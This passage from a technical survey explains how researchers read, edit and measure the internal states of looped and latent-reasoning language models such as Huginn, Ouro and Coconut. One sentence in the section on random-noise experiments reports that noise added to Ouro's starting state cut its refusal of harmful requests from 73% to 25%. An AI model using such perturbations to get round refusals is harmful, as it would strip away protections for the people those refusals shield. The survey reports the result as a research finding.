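$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + \text{(attention and MLP terms)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and $e$ is the encoded input. The *spectral radius* of $A$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If we ignore the last term and the spectral radius is below 1, any difference between two starting states eventually shrinks toward zero. For example, in one dimension, $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + e$ approaches $2e$ from any starting state. Without injection, a standard residual stream carries the old state forward unchanged, so $A$ is the identity matrix, its spectral radius is 1, and those differences persist.

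The measured spectral radius is 0.24 for Huginn and, among the converted models, 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama, and 0.52 for OLMo-2. But the linear analysis applies only to Parcae and the converted models. Huginn and Ouro rescale the residual stream, so the equation doesn't hold for them, and Huginn's low value doesn't explain its stability.

Blayney and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops, replacing $A$ with a single number, $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.25$, the mixing profile stayed nearly the same up to 128 loops and predictions did not get worse. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, the profile drifted, and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

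### Constant attention, changing effects

None of this shows that a layer has the same effect on the answer at each loop. In the earlier example of a state that halves at every step, if the component adds exactly 1 at each of eight loops, the state approaches a fixed point of 2. Yet ablating the component at loop 8 lowers the output by 1, while ablating it at loop 7 lowers the output by 0.5, and at loop 1 by only 1/128.

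In a nonlinear network, the early loops can also matter more than the late ones, because they may determine which fixed point the state reaches, while the later, more regular loops only preserve the result. Huginn shows some sign of this. Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its states to pick the right answer to science questions, and accuracy rose for about ten loops, then levelled off. An average over 32 loops would give most of its weight to the loops after that rise.

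Averaging attention patterns over all heads could also easily hide a difference confined to the few that affect the answer. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B to track a letter as it passes from person to person. They then trained a linear map that changes the state before loops 2 to 4. With the map, the model followed eight transfers correctly in 251 of 256 cases, compared with none without it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads at loop 4 from a run with the map into a run without it gave 248 correct answers, but copying patterns from the wrong loop gave none.

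Wu and colleagues also trained a two-layer block to follow eight links through a graph, with feedback only on the final answer. The decoded position advanced about one node per loop on some inputs and about two on others. Changing only the state that entered an extra loop made the same frozen layers move one node (99.6% accuracy) or two (98.2%). The same weights can evidently perform more than one operation, depending on the state they receive.

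A state with the right content may still be unusable at a different loop. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied small models that follow chains of relations between entities. In one design, a newly computed entity worked well as input to the next relation, with a score of 0.650. After further loops, the score fell to 0.038, although a lens still read the correct entity from the state 96.9% of the time. A researcher who tracked only the lens readout would have missed this change. Adding a fixed direction to the later state restored the score to 0.698.

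### A Sokoban network with a known algorithm

A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, is the clearest example of roles that do and don't stay constant. It runs three layers three times before each move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of its algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain channels, each a grid the size of the board, store the plan. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will be pushed right. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining channels.

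At each step, the weights connecting these channels extend the plan by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at walls and other obstacles stop the paths from growing further. Because these weights play the same role at every step, pooling over steps is a sensible way to study it. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40×40 level, although it was trained on 10×10 boards.

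Other weights make the plan channels for different directions suppress one another. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes grow for several steps, and the network settles on one at the box's square at a particular step during the second move. Removing the suppressing connections leaves both routes active. These weights are also the same at every step, but their effect depends on when the two routes compete. Averaging over the whole run would dilute this effect, and the critical step will differ from level to level.

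### Deciding when a token has converged

The simplest test of convergence, whether the state changes little from one loop to the next, can wrongly suggest that a model has converged. Blayney and colleagues found that these changes also become small in Ouro, whose state never settles. Similarly, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows by ever smaller amounts but has no limit. Comparing only the directions of states can also mislead. In untrained models without input injection, the state sometimes grew so large that each loop hardly altered its direction, although it kept growing.

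In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test for Huginn. They count a token as converged at loop $r$ if its state changes by less than 2% at that loop and at every later loop they observe. Tokens converge at different loops, and tokens later in the sequence often converge before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and its convergence loop is only 0.14. The requirement about later loops matters because a token that seems settled could still change when an earlier token it attends to changes.

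Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, looks at the output instead and counts a token as unconverged if its predicted word distribution changes by more than a small threshold. In a small language model trained with eight loops on average, the median token converged by loop 6. The share of unconverged tokens was 33% at loop 7, 10% at loop 8 and 0.1% by loop 16. Spaces converged first and content words last. An average over tokens at loop 7 therefore mixes converged tokens with an unconverged minority that contains a disproportionate share of content words.

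In Huginn, the states of a few tokens never converge and instead circle in an orbit or move steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this in about 0.02% of tokens on GSM8K, or 0.14% after a long prompt describing the model's persona, though these figures depend on thresholds they set by eye. Orbits need not be rare in every model; a small parity model discussed later cycles through four states.

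Interventions can also test convergence. Huang and colleagues report that letting every loop read what earlier tokens stored at their final loop, instead of at the same loop, barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but makes Ouro's collapse. This suggests that Huginn's loops are nearly interchangeable for this purpose, which fits Wang and Reid's finding that content persists across Huginn's loops but forms and disappears within each of Ouro's.

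### Stopping early and looping too long

If tokens finish at different times, a model can save computation by stopping each one separately. Logan's rule freezes a token once its output distribution stops changing. It averaged 4.94 loops per token and matched the quality of running every token for eight. A classifier trained to predict the stopping point from the state needed an average of 7.99 loops to do as well. The test covered only one trained model of that size.

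An output that has stopped changing may still be wrong. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that chain many facts together. A rule that stopped the loops once the prediction was steady often did so too early, while the model was still uncertain. Results improved when the rule also required low entropy, meaning a confident prediction.

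Stopping one token can also damage the computation for others. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained small models to simulate a machine that changes state with each of 32 input symbols. The answer for symbol $k$ first appears at loop $k$. In models that retain almost all their answers, freezing each position as soon as its answer appeared cut accuracy on the final symbol from 100% to about 4%. Freezing four loops later did not reduce accuracy. A maze-solving network from earlier research gave the same result. It solved none of 32 mazes when each pixel was frozen as soon as its answer appeared, and all of them when each pixel was frozen four loops later.

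Running for too long creates a different problem, called *overthinking*, in which further loops spoil a correct answer. The next table compares models at their usual number of loops and well beyond it. *SanSi* (2026) describes a looped model that chooses among fixed answers, and the other rows come from Zhou and Logan. Logan's results are prediction losses, so lower is better.

| Model | Usual loops | Extended loops | Result |
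|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, trained on the last answer only | 32 | 64 | 100% → 22.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, trained on one random position per example | 32 | 64 | 100% → 99.8% |
| *SanSi*, trained with four loops | 4 | 8 | 70.8% → 69.6% |
| *SanSi*, trained with eight loops | 8 | 16 | 72.0% → 70.1% |
| Logan, small model, always four loops in training | 4 | 16 | 1.97 → 2.50 |
| Logan, larger model, random loop count in training | 8 | 32 | 3.20 → 3.20 |

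Input injection, where the model reads the input again at every loop, seems to help. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compared eight models from four families. Those with injection improved or levelled off with extra loops, while reasoning models that only carried their state forward got worse with each extra loop. But injection isn't enough on its own. Zhou and colleagues' models all have it, and those trained only on the last answer still lost most of their answers. Kohli and colleagues also found that adding injection did not eliminate overthinking in their task.

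Training seems to matter at least as much. A model that always stops at the same loop during training isn't trained to keep its answer readable in later loops. When Zhou and colleagues varied the stopping point between loops 32 and 40 instead of fixing it at 36, accuracy at loop 64 rose from 30.0% to 85.6%. Architecture can also limit how much performance degrades. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), changing how information is carried between passes cut the increase in loss after extra passes from 0.454 to 0.060 in the smallest model.

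### Matching loops between runs of different length

Suppose a researcher runs Huginn on one prompt for 8 loops and again for 32, starting from the same random state. The core receives no information about how many loops will follow, so the first 8 loops are identical in both runs. *Aligning by index*, which compares loop 5 with loop 5, is therefore the right way to describe what a layer computes.

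Aligning runs by loop number is wrong for comparing effects. If each loop halves earlier contributions, a contribution at loop 5 shrinks to an eighth of its size by loop 8, but to less than a hundred-millionth by loop 32. *Aligning by distance from the end* avoids this problem by comparing loop 5 of 8 with loop 29 of 32, since three loops follow each. However, the states at those two loops may be very different, because the model may still be working on the problem at loop 5 but have finished long before loop 29.

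Index alignment also becomes unreliable when the models or prompts differ. *SanSi*'s four-loop model gets worse between loops 4 and 8, while its eight-loop model stays flat. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) shows that training a model to choose when to stop also changes its intermediate states, because the stopping probabilities weight the training penalty, as in Ouro. Loop 3 in such a model may have a different role from loop 3 in a model trained with a fixed weight on each loop.

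Prompt length alone can have a large effect. Liang and colleagues compared a 30-token input with its first 20 tokens in a model that runs as many loops as the input has tokens. Both runs should have reached the same intermediate result at the same loop. For relations 12 to 19, the longer run got the next result right only 5.5% of the time. Replacing its state with the one from the same loop of the shorter run raised this to 83.6%, so the two states were far from equivalent.

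*Aligning by convergence* compares tokens at the loop where each one settles, or a fixed number of loops before it. It suits models such as Huginn, where tokens settle after different numbers of loops. It also suits the models in *Solve the Loop* (2026), which loop until the remaining change is small rather than a set number of times. It has no clear meaning for Ouro or for orbiting tokens. The result also depends on the threshold for settling and on whether the researcher measures states or outputs.

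When a task has known intermediate results, it is better to align loops by how far the computation has progressed. For Zhou and colleagues' machine, this means counting loops from when each position's answer appears, so position 8 at loop 10 matches position 20 at loop 22. They tested whether the state when an answer appears drives what follows by copying one vector, at position 8 and loop 8, from a run with different earlier inputs. In ten models, every later answer exactly matched the other run's in all 237 pairs where the two runs should have differed.

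## Reading and editing the state of a looped language model

Zhou and colleagues knew every intermediate result their models should reach. But when a language model completes a sentence about Peru, nobody can say in advance what its state should contain after loop 5. Researchers therefore use a lens to translate the state into words, then edit the state to test whether the answer depends on the content they read from it.

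### Looking for hidden arithmetic in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn, which they ran for 16 loops. They gave it sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to return only the answer. If the model works through the steps in its state, the intermediate result, 6, should become readable at an earlier loop than the answer, 7.

Their simplest tool was the logit lens, which applies the output matrix $W_U$ to the state $h$ after any layer:

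$$\text{scores} = \text{norm}(h)\,W_U$$

Here norm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ has one column per token. Sorting the scores ranks the tokens, and the token at rank 1 is the best guess at that point. They also used a *coda lens*, which first passes the state through Huginn's two coda layers, as the model does after its last loop.

Huginn answered only 19% of 2,000 such questions correctly. Of these, Lu and colleagues kept 67 whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both digits climbed quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead of the intermediate one. In most examples the two switched places around loop 6. Lu and colleagues suggest the model may be re-evaluating its answer there, but did not test this.

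The two lenses often gave different readings of the same state. After the fourth and last layer of the core, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". In normal use the coda receives only the fourth layer's output, which may be why the coda lens works best there. Lu and colleagues tracked the digits with the logit lens after the third layer and the coda lens after the fourth.

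Extra loops also improved accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of problems with 4 loops and 4.9% with 32, with no further gain up to 256 loops. With written reasoning, it solved 24.9%. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in the state, though it might exist in a form too subtle or too spread out for their lenses to detect.

### The Jacobian lens

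The logit lens works only if a middle state already represents words in the same way as the final state. The Jacobian lens estimates a translation between the two. For a state $h_v$ at virtual layer $v$ and some later target state, it uses the matrix

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{target}}}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

The fraction is the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each number in the target state changes when each number in $h_v$ changes slightly. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many prompts and token positions. *U-Space* (2026) explains that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's general meaning with its role in that prompt, and averaging is meant to keep only the general meaning.

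The Jacobian lens reads a state by multiplying it by $J_v$ and then applying the output matrix. If $J_v$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, the result is the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two lenses on a question about the Mona Lisa. At 16% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens lists rival painters, while the logit lens lists nothing related. From 64% of the depth onward, the two lenses give almost the same readings.

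The average can look very different from the Jacobian of any one prompt, because opposite effects on different prompts cancel. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, split the size of the averaged response to a change in direction $x$ into three factors:

$$\lVert J x \rVert = a(x)\,\rho_\tau(x)\,\rho_c(x)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response in individual cases. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the responses agree across later token positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). For example, a direction with an average response of 2 and agreements of 0.5 and 0.1 has a strength of only $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. The lens therefore favours directions that have the same effect almost everywhere, and it can miss one that matters a lot in a few contexts. The directions it favours may also account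 for very little of the variation in the state.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the reading as an approximate forecast of the words the model will soon produce. Ostrow and colleagues object that part of the argument assumes normally distributed states, whereas real transformer states contain a few numbers far larger than the rest.

### Unrolling the loop in practice

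Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses to Ouro-2.6B, to Huginn with 16 loops and, for comparison, to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer language model. All three models processed the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Existing lens software is designed for a list of layers that each run once, so Wang and Reid gave it a list of virtual layers, each with its own hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the layer does. In Huginn, a hook assigned to a core layer at loop 5 records the state only at that loop, not during the layer's other 15 runs. Software for computing derivatives handles shared weights automatically, so each prompt's Jacobian is exact for the unrolled graph.

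The researcher still has to choose which state each lens targets. Wang and Reid first targeted the final state with every lens, as one would in an ordinary model. In Ouro's first three loops, these lenses produced punctuation, even though the states there held information. The Jacobians from these early loops to the final state differ so much between prompts that they mostly cancel when averaged. Multiplying by what remains gives a similar, uninformative vector for every state.

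They then fitted lenses with nearer targets, using the end of each loop in Ouro and the ends of loops 4, 8, 12 and 16 in Huginn. Ouro's loop ends are good targets because training applies the output head to each of them. Even the logit lens works well there. At the end of loop 3, its top token matches the model's final choice for 92% of tokens. One layer before the end of loop 4, it matches for only 71%, although far more of the computation is complete.

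### What the lenses read in Ouro

One test prompt was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Completing it requires identifying the country as Italy, which the prompt does not name. In the middle layers of loop 1, the lens shows "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In loop 2 it shows "Italy", which remains readable in loops 3 and 4.

On an easier prompt, which asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranks first by the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, the state at the end of loop 2 already gives "eighty", but the answer does not settle in the middle layers until loop 4. Wang and Reid conclude that harder tasks take more loops.

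Three prompts are not much evidence for that, and a larger comparison found no such pattern within a single type of task. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* ran Ouro on mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty and counted how often the top token changed from loop to loop. The count differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels. In Ouro and two other models, 76–89% of the tokens in generated answers had their final top choice after one loop. But most tokens in an answer are easy to predict from the words before them, so averages over all tokens could hide the few that need several loops.

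Readings can also help explain a wrong answer. Wang and Reid asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, and counted the places (combinations of layer and token position) where a word made up a substantial part of the state. Ouro correctly answered the lira. Its count for "euro" fell from 259 places in loop 2 to 188 in loop 4, while its count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the run. Huginn answered the euro, and words for Italy or its currency appeared in only 5 places across the 67 layers the lenses cover.

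Wang and Reid also tested whether the lens map could carry "Italy" from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3. Both states contain the concept, but applying the map to the first state loses it. In Qwen, a map across 39 layers preserves the concept, even though that map reproduces the state as a whole less accurately. They infer that each of Ouro's loops turns its results into a form close to output words, which the next loop has to encode again.

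The information may still pass between loops. Ouro has no input injection, so everything that loop 3 can use about the riddle has to arrive in the states that loop 2 passes on. The average map is linear, so it would miss a concept that a nonlinear computation carries across or reconstructs.

### Huginn's moving window

In Huginn, each lens reads reliably only in the one or two loops before its target. Wang and Reid asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi and noted where "Tokyo" ranked first:

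| Lens target | Loops where "Tokyo" ranks first |
|---|---|
| End of loop 4 | 2–3 |
| End of loop 8 | 7 |
| End of loop 12 | 10–11 |
| Final state | 14–15 |

The four lenses together show that the answer is present from loop 2 or 3 onward. A researcher using only the last lens would conclude that it forms near the end of the run. Other lenses, aimed at the end of every loop, confirm that content stays readable at a similar rate through most of the run.

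### How far the two studies of Huginn conflict

Lu and colleagues found little sign of reasoning in Huginn's state, but Wang and Reid could read words for answers in it almost from the start. Most of this difference comes from what they were looking for. Lu and colleagues checked whether the intermediate result appeared before the final one, while Wang and Reid checked whether a word was readable at all. "Tokyo", for example, is a final answer, and the intermediate result would be "Japan". Wang and Reid report one intermediate word, "French", which appears by loop 3 for a question about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower. They do not show that Huginn's intermediate results generally appear before its answers, so Lu and colleagues' main negative finding still stands.

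The studies seem to contradict each other about the last layer of the core. Lu and colleagues got unrelated words when they applied the logit lens there, but Wang and Reid found that the lens's probability for the correct next token peaks at that layer within each loop. Lu and colleagues read the final position of arithmetic questions, while Wang and Reid averaged over all positions in ordinary conversations. Neither study tested whether this difference in method explains the conflicting results.

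Evidence from a much smaller model supports the view that intermediate results can stay hidden. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter looped transformer on 2,000 invented facts and tested it on questions that chain up to ten of them. The answer typically first ranked first at loop 1 for the shortest chains and at loop 4 for the longest, but the intermediate entities never became readable through the output matrix. A Jacobian lens might have found them, but Lam-Muir did not use one.

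Huginn's early states do contain usable predictions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, take the state after the first loop, $h_1$, and push the final state $h_R$ further away from it:

$$h' = h_R + \omega\,(h_R - h_1)$$

Here $\omega$ sets the strength of the push. Without retraining, the push raised Huginn's score on a set of programming problems from 22.6% to 31.7%. The gain suggests that the difference between early and late states points roughly from worse predictions towards better ones. It does not show whether the improvement comes from separate reasoning steps.

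### When the lens maps repeat

A looped model applies the same weights at every loop, but whether its lens maps are also the same at every loop depends on where they end. In the earlier example of a state that halves at every step, a contribution at step 1 of 3 reaches the output at a quarter of its size, and a contribution at step 2 reaches it at half. The maps from each step to the end of the run therefore differ, even though the rule never changes. The map from each step to the next is always 0.5.

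Wang and Reid found the same contrast in the trained models. They compared maps by their cosine, which is 1 for maps that are identical up to scale and 0 for unrelated ones. When all of Ouro's maps end at the final state, the maps for neighbouring virtual layers have a cosine of 0.989, and the cosine falls smoothly to 0.087 for layers 190 apart. The maps for two runs of the same layer have an average cosine of 0.676, slightly below the 0.711 for all pairs. The similarity between maps therefore depends only on position in the unrolled graph, and sharing weights does not increase it.

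The repetition appears when each map instead targets the end of a nearby loop. In Ouro, maps for layers equally far from their targets have an average cosine similarity of 0.885. In Huginn, maps to the ends of loops 8 and 12 have a cosine similarity of 0.9991, but shifting one set by a single loop reduces it to 0.43. A lens fitted to one of Huginn's loops can therefore be used for the others, which saves a great deal of computation. Most of Huginn's states approach fixed points, so this close agreement is less surprising than it would be in a model whose states keep changing.

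Combining short maps into a long one is less reliable. For a single prompt, multiplying the Jacobians of two successive stretches of the network gives the exact Jacobian of both together. This can fail for Jacobians averaged over prompts. If two successive maps both multiply by 1 on half the prompts and by −1 on the other half, their product is always 1, but each average is 0, so the product of the averages is also 0.

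In Ouro, multiplying the average maps for the computation before and after a loop end closely matches a single map fitted directly across both, with cosines of 0.94 to 1.00. In Huginn, the cosines range from 0.25 to 0.84, because the computations on the two sides vary together from prompt to prompt. Researchers can therefore fit Ouro's loops separately and multiply the results, but for Huginn they have to fit maps over long spans directly.

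### Huginn recomputes its answer from the input

"Tokyo" stays readable in Huginn's state for more than twelve loops. The state could be storing the word, or each loop could be recomputing it from the injected input $e$. Wang and Reid tested this by changing $e$ partway through the run without editing the state.

Weakening the input $e$ to a quarter of its normal strength or less changed the predicted next token for all eight prompts, even when only the last four loops were affected. Removing $e$ completely from loop 8 onward moved the answer's median rank from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. But Huginn never runs without its input in training, so this could partly reflect general damage.

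Their second test avoided the problem by replacing $e$ with the encoding of another prompt of the same length that differed in one word, so the core still received a normal input. The final output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came as late as loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one ranked close to first within about four.

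Huginn's state therefore retains information only briefly, and an answer stays readable because the model keeps regenerating it from the input. The test used only three pairs of prompts, but all three gave the same result. This brief retention also explains why the lens maps can no longer track content after about two loops.

Experiments with random noise support the same conclusion. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* added noise to the starting state at the last prompt token. Huginn's answers stayed as fluent and relevant as before, even when the noise was fifty times as large as the state. This is expected because Huginn's training always starts from random numbers. In Ouro, the starting state is the prompt itself. With noise twice the size of that state, the 1.4-billion-parameter version refused 25% of harmful requests, down from 73%. Noise four times the size of the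 state produced broken or unrelated text.

### Swapping one concept for another

A lens can also supply a direction for editing. If $w_u$ is the output matrix's vector for token $u$, the direction at virtual layer $v$ is

$$d = \frac{J_v^\top w_u}{\lVert J_v^\top w_u \rVert}$$

Moving the state along $d$ should make the model more likely to output $u$. To swap two concepts, Wang and Reid remove the part of the state that lies along the first concept's direction and add it back along the second concept's direction. For a prompt whose answer depends on France, they might replace France with Italy. The trial succeeds if the model then gives the correct answer for Italy.

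They ran 192 such trials, 48 each for countries, months, animals and numbers. Swaps succeeded in 42% of trials in Qwen. In Ouro, editing loops 2, 3 and 4 succeeded in 38% of trials, and editing only loop 3 succeeded in 29%. The table gives the number of successes for the other conditions. It omits number swaps because they never worked in either looped model. A window is the stretch of loops in which one of Huginn's lenses is reliable.

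| Edited part | Countries | Months | Animals | Share of all 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2–4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38% |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 21% |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 25% |
| Ouro, loops 2–4, double strength | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7% |
| Huginn, last three windows | 12 | 10 | 3 | 13% |
| Huginn, last window only | 12 | 10 | 3 | 13% |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3% |

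Early and late edits in Ouro fail for different reasons. Wang and Reid tracked the ranks of the original and new answers at the end of every loop. When an edit at loop 2 fails, it has usually worked at first. The new answer reaches a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop, then slips to 44 by loop 4, while the original returns to first place. This is re-derivation, meaning that the later loops have computed the original concept again.

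No loop runs after loop 4, so re-derivation cannot undo an edit made there, but the edit can come too late. In the failed trials, the original answer already ranks first when loop 4 begins, and the edit raises the new answer only to a median rank of 11. An edit at loop 3 comes somewhat late and can also be partly undone by re-derivation in loop 4. When edits at all three loops succeed, they push the original answer down to a median rank of 294.

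Wang and Reid conclude that an edit to Ouro has to continue through every remaining loop. The results for individual categories only partly support this. For countries, editing loop 2 or loop 4 alone works almost as well as editing all three loops, but for animals it works much less well. They point out that the directions for different countries are well separated, with an average cosine of 0.36, compared with 0.67 for months. But animals, at 0.39, are almost as well separated, so something else must also matter.

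The three single-loop success rates sum to 75%, about twice the rate for editing all three loops. Many country swaps succeed with an edit at either loop 2 or loop 4, so adding the rates counts those swaps more than once. Doubling the edit strength does not help either, probably because it pushes the state outside the range that the layers can use.

In Huginn, editing only the last window produces the same number of successes in each category as editing all three. Earlier edits fade before they can affect the output. Huginn's low success rate is partly due to its weaker ability, since it answered only 44% of the unedited questions correctly, compared with 66% for Ouro.

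Huginn does much better when the edit replaces a word it is about to output. The replacement appears among its top five tokens in 124 of 126 trials, compared with 80% of trials in Ouro. But when Wang and Reid inserted a concept unrelated to the prompt and asked the model what it was thinking about, Huginn never named any of the 97 concepts they tried, while Ouro ranked the inserted concept first 31% of the time. They attribute the difference to Ouro's training, which applies the output head after every loop. Huginn's input injection could also erase a concept that the prompt does not contain. Qwen has no input injection and also fails the test, so injection can't explain its failure, but Qwen differs from Ouro in many other ways.

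### Deleting one direction or ten

Wang and Reid also deleted concepts from the state. They first removed the direction of a concept the answer depended on, using only questions the model had answered correctly. In a second version, they removed the ten lens directions that together best described the state at each layer and token position. The table shows how many answers remained correct.

| Where the directions were removed | One direction | Ten directions |
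|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2–4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Huginn, last three windows | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |

Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer, and removing ten random directions left 37 of 42 answers intact in Ouro and 26 of 28 in Huginn. The damage therefore depends on which directions are removed.

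Deleting one concept at loop 2 changes none of Ouro's answers, the same zero single-step effect as in the redundancy example. Loop 2 still contributes, as the ten-direction result shows, because the model can rebuild a missing concept only if enough of the surrounding information remains. Ouro cannot read its input again, so removing ten directions at every token may also remove the information loop 3 would have used to work out the answer.

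Wang and Reid did not freeze what the later loops write, so either kind of redundancy described earlier could explain why all 42 answers survived. In their account, every loop encodes its content anew, which suggests that loop 3 would have computed the concept anyway.

Huginn recovers from an early deletion of either size because its input stays intact. Too little computation remains after a deletion in the last window for the model to recover.

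All these results come from one released checkpoint per architecture. Wang and Reid repeated the study on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and got similar results. Swaps succeeded in 35% of trials across loops 2 to 4, and removing ten directions at loop 2 left 4 of 38 answers intact. But that model is a further-trained copy of the same checkpoint. Ouro and Huginn also differ in input injection, in whether training scores every loop, and in their training data, so comparing them can't show which difference makes Ouro re-encode its content at each loop. Showing that would take models that differ in only one respect.

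### Errors that give no warning

Several mistakes in studies of looped models produce plausible numbers without an error message. Wang and Reid describe four that can occur while recording states or computing derivatives:

| Mistake | Result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Using an ordinary hook on a looped layer | Only the last loop's state remains | Check that each loop gives different activations |
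| Running Huginn's loops without tracking gradients | Every Jacobian through the loops is exactly zero | Check for a nonzero Jacobian at every loop |
| Drawing a new random starting state for each run | The average mixes different computations | Fix the random seed and check that repeated runs match exactly |
| Leaving gradient checkpointing on | The code assigns states to the wrong loops | Turn it off |

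The second mistake is easy to make because Huginn's software divides its loops into a group that tracks gradients and a group that does not. If the user supplies a single number of loops, all of them go into the group without gradients. The user has to request zero loops without gradients and 16 with them. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by running layers again during the gradient calculation. Each extra run triggers the hooks, which makes the code's loop count wrong.

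Unequal distances between layers and lens targets can create a false trend even when the software works correctly. With the original four lenses, later loops in Huginn were on average closer to a target than earlier ones, and the number of readable words rose steadily, as if content were accumulating. The trend disappeared after Wang and Reid added lenses until every loop had its own target. Each loop through the middle of the run then had between 31 and 44 places where the tracked words were readable, and the coda had 92.

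A lens can also miss a concept that the model holds but isn't using yet, because the Jacobian measures how the state affects a target and can be near zero for such a concept. When the three models had to remember lists of words, the lens found at most 2.4 words at a time. A different way of counting, applied to the same lenses, roughly doubled the totals. Wang and Reid therefore treat these figures as limits of the lens, not of the models' memory.

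Most lenses hide the size of the state because they rescale it before producing word scores. Two states that point in the same direction but differ a thousandfold in length therefore give the same reading. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) trained small looped models that do not rescale the state between loops. Although they scored the prediction after every loop during training, the state's length grew to about 39,000 in a 44-million-parameter model. Adding a small penalty on length kept it at 17.

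Later loops then barely change the state's direction, as in the untrained models without input injection, so the word scores hardly change and the computation can look finished. Recording the state's length alongside each reading would reveal the problem.

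## Reasoning in latent steps that are never written out

Coconut and CODI reason in vectors instead of words. They usually take six latent steps per question, few enough that researchers can remove each one in turn and see what changes.

### How Coconut and CODI learn their latent steps

Both models feed their last hidden state back as the next input. If $F$ is the model, $e_1, \ldots, e_t$ are the latent inputs so far and $h_t$ is the last hidden state, then

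$$h_t = F(\text{question}, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

In Coconut, $g$ leaves the state unchanged, while in CODI it is a small two-layer network. After the last latent step, a marker token switches the model back to text to write its answer.

Coconut's training replaces the steps of written solutions with latent steps in stages. It first replaces the opening step, then the first two, and so on until only the answer remains as text. Training penalises errors only in the remaining text, so a latent step has to help predict that text but doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* reports 34.1% accuracy on GSM8K with the stages and 14.4% without them, which is slightly below the 16.5% of a model that answers immediately.

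Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one model in two roles. As teacher, it reads the question and a written solution. As student, it reads the question and produces six latent steps. Both then reach the phrase "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\bigl|h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\bigr|$$

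Here $M$ is the number of layers, and the gradient changes only the student's side. Two other terms train the teacher to write solutions and the student to answer correctly. The matching happens only at the colon, so no latent step has its own target. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, CODI solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 44.1% for a model trained to write out its reasoning. Without the matching term, CODI solved 24.5%.

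The CODI and Coconut teams both found readable content in the latent steps. When CODI answered correctly and the reference solution had one intermediate result, that result was among the top five decoded tokens 97.1% of the time. With three intermediate results, the match rate was 75.0%. The Coconut team used ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must follow a chain of statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus" through many dead ends. In one puzzle, the most probable next category after one latent step was "lempus", at 0.33. After two steps it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87. The team concluded that Coconut keeps several paths open at once, much like a breadth-first search.

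### Removing one latent step

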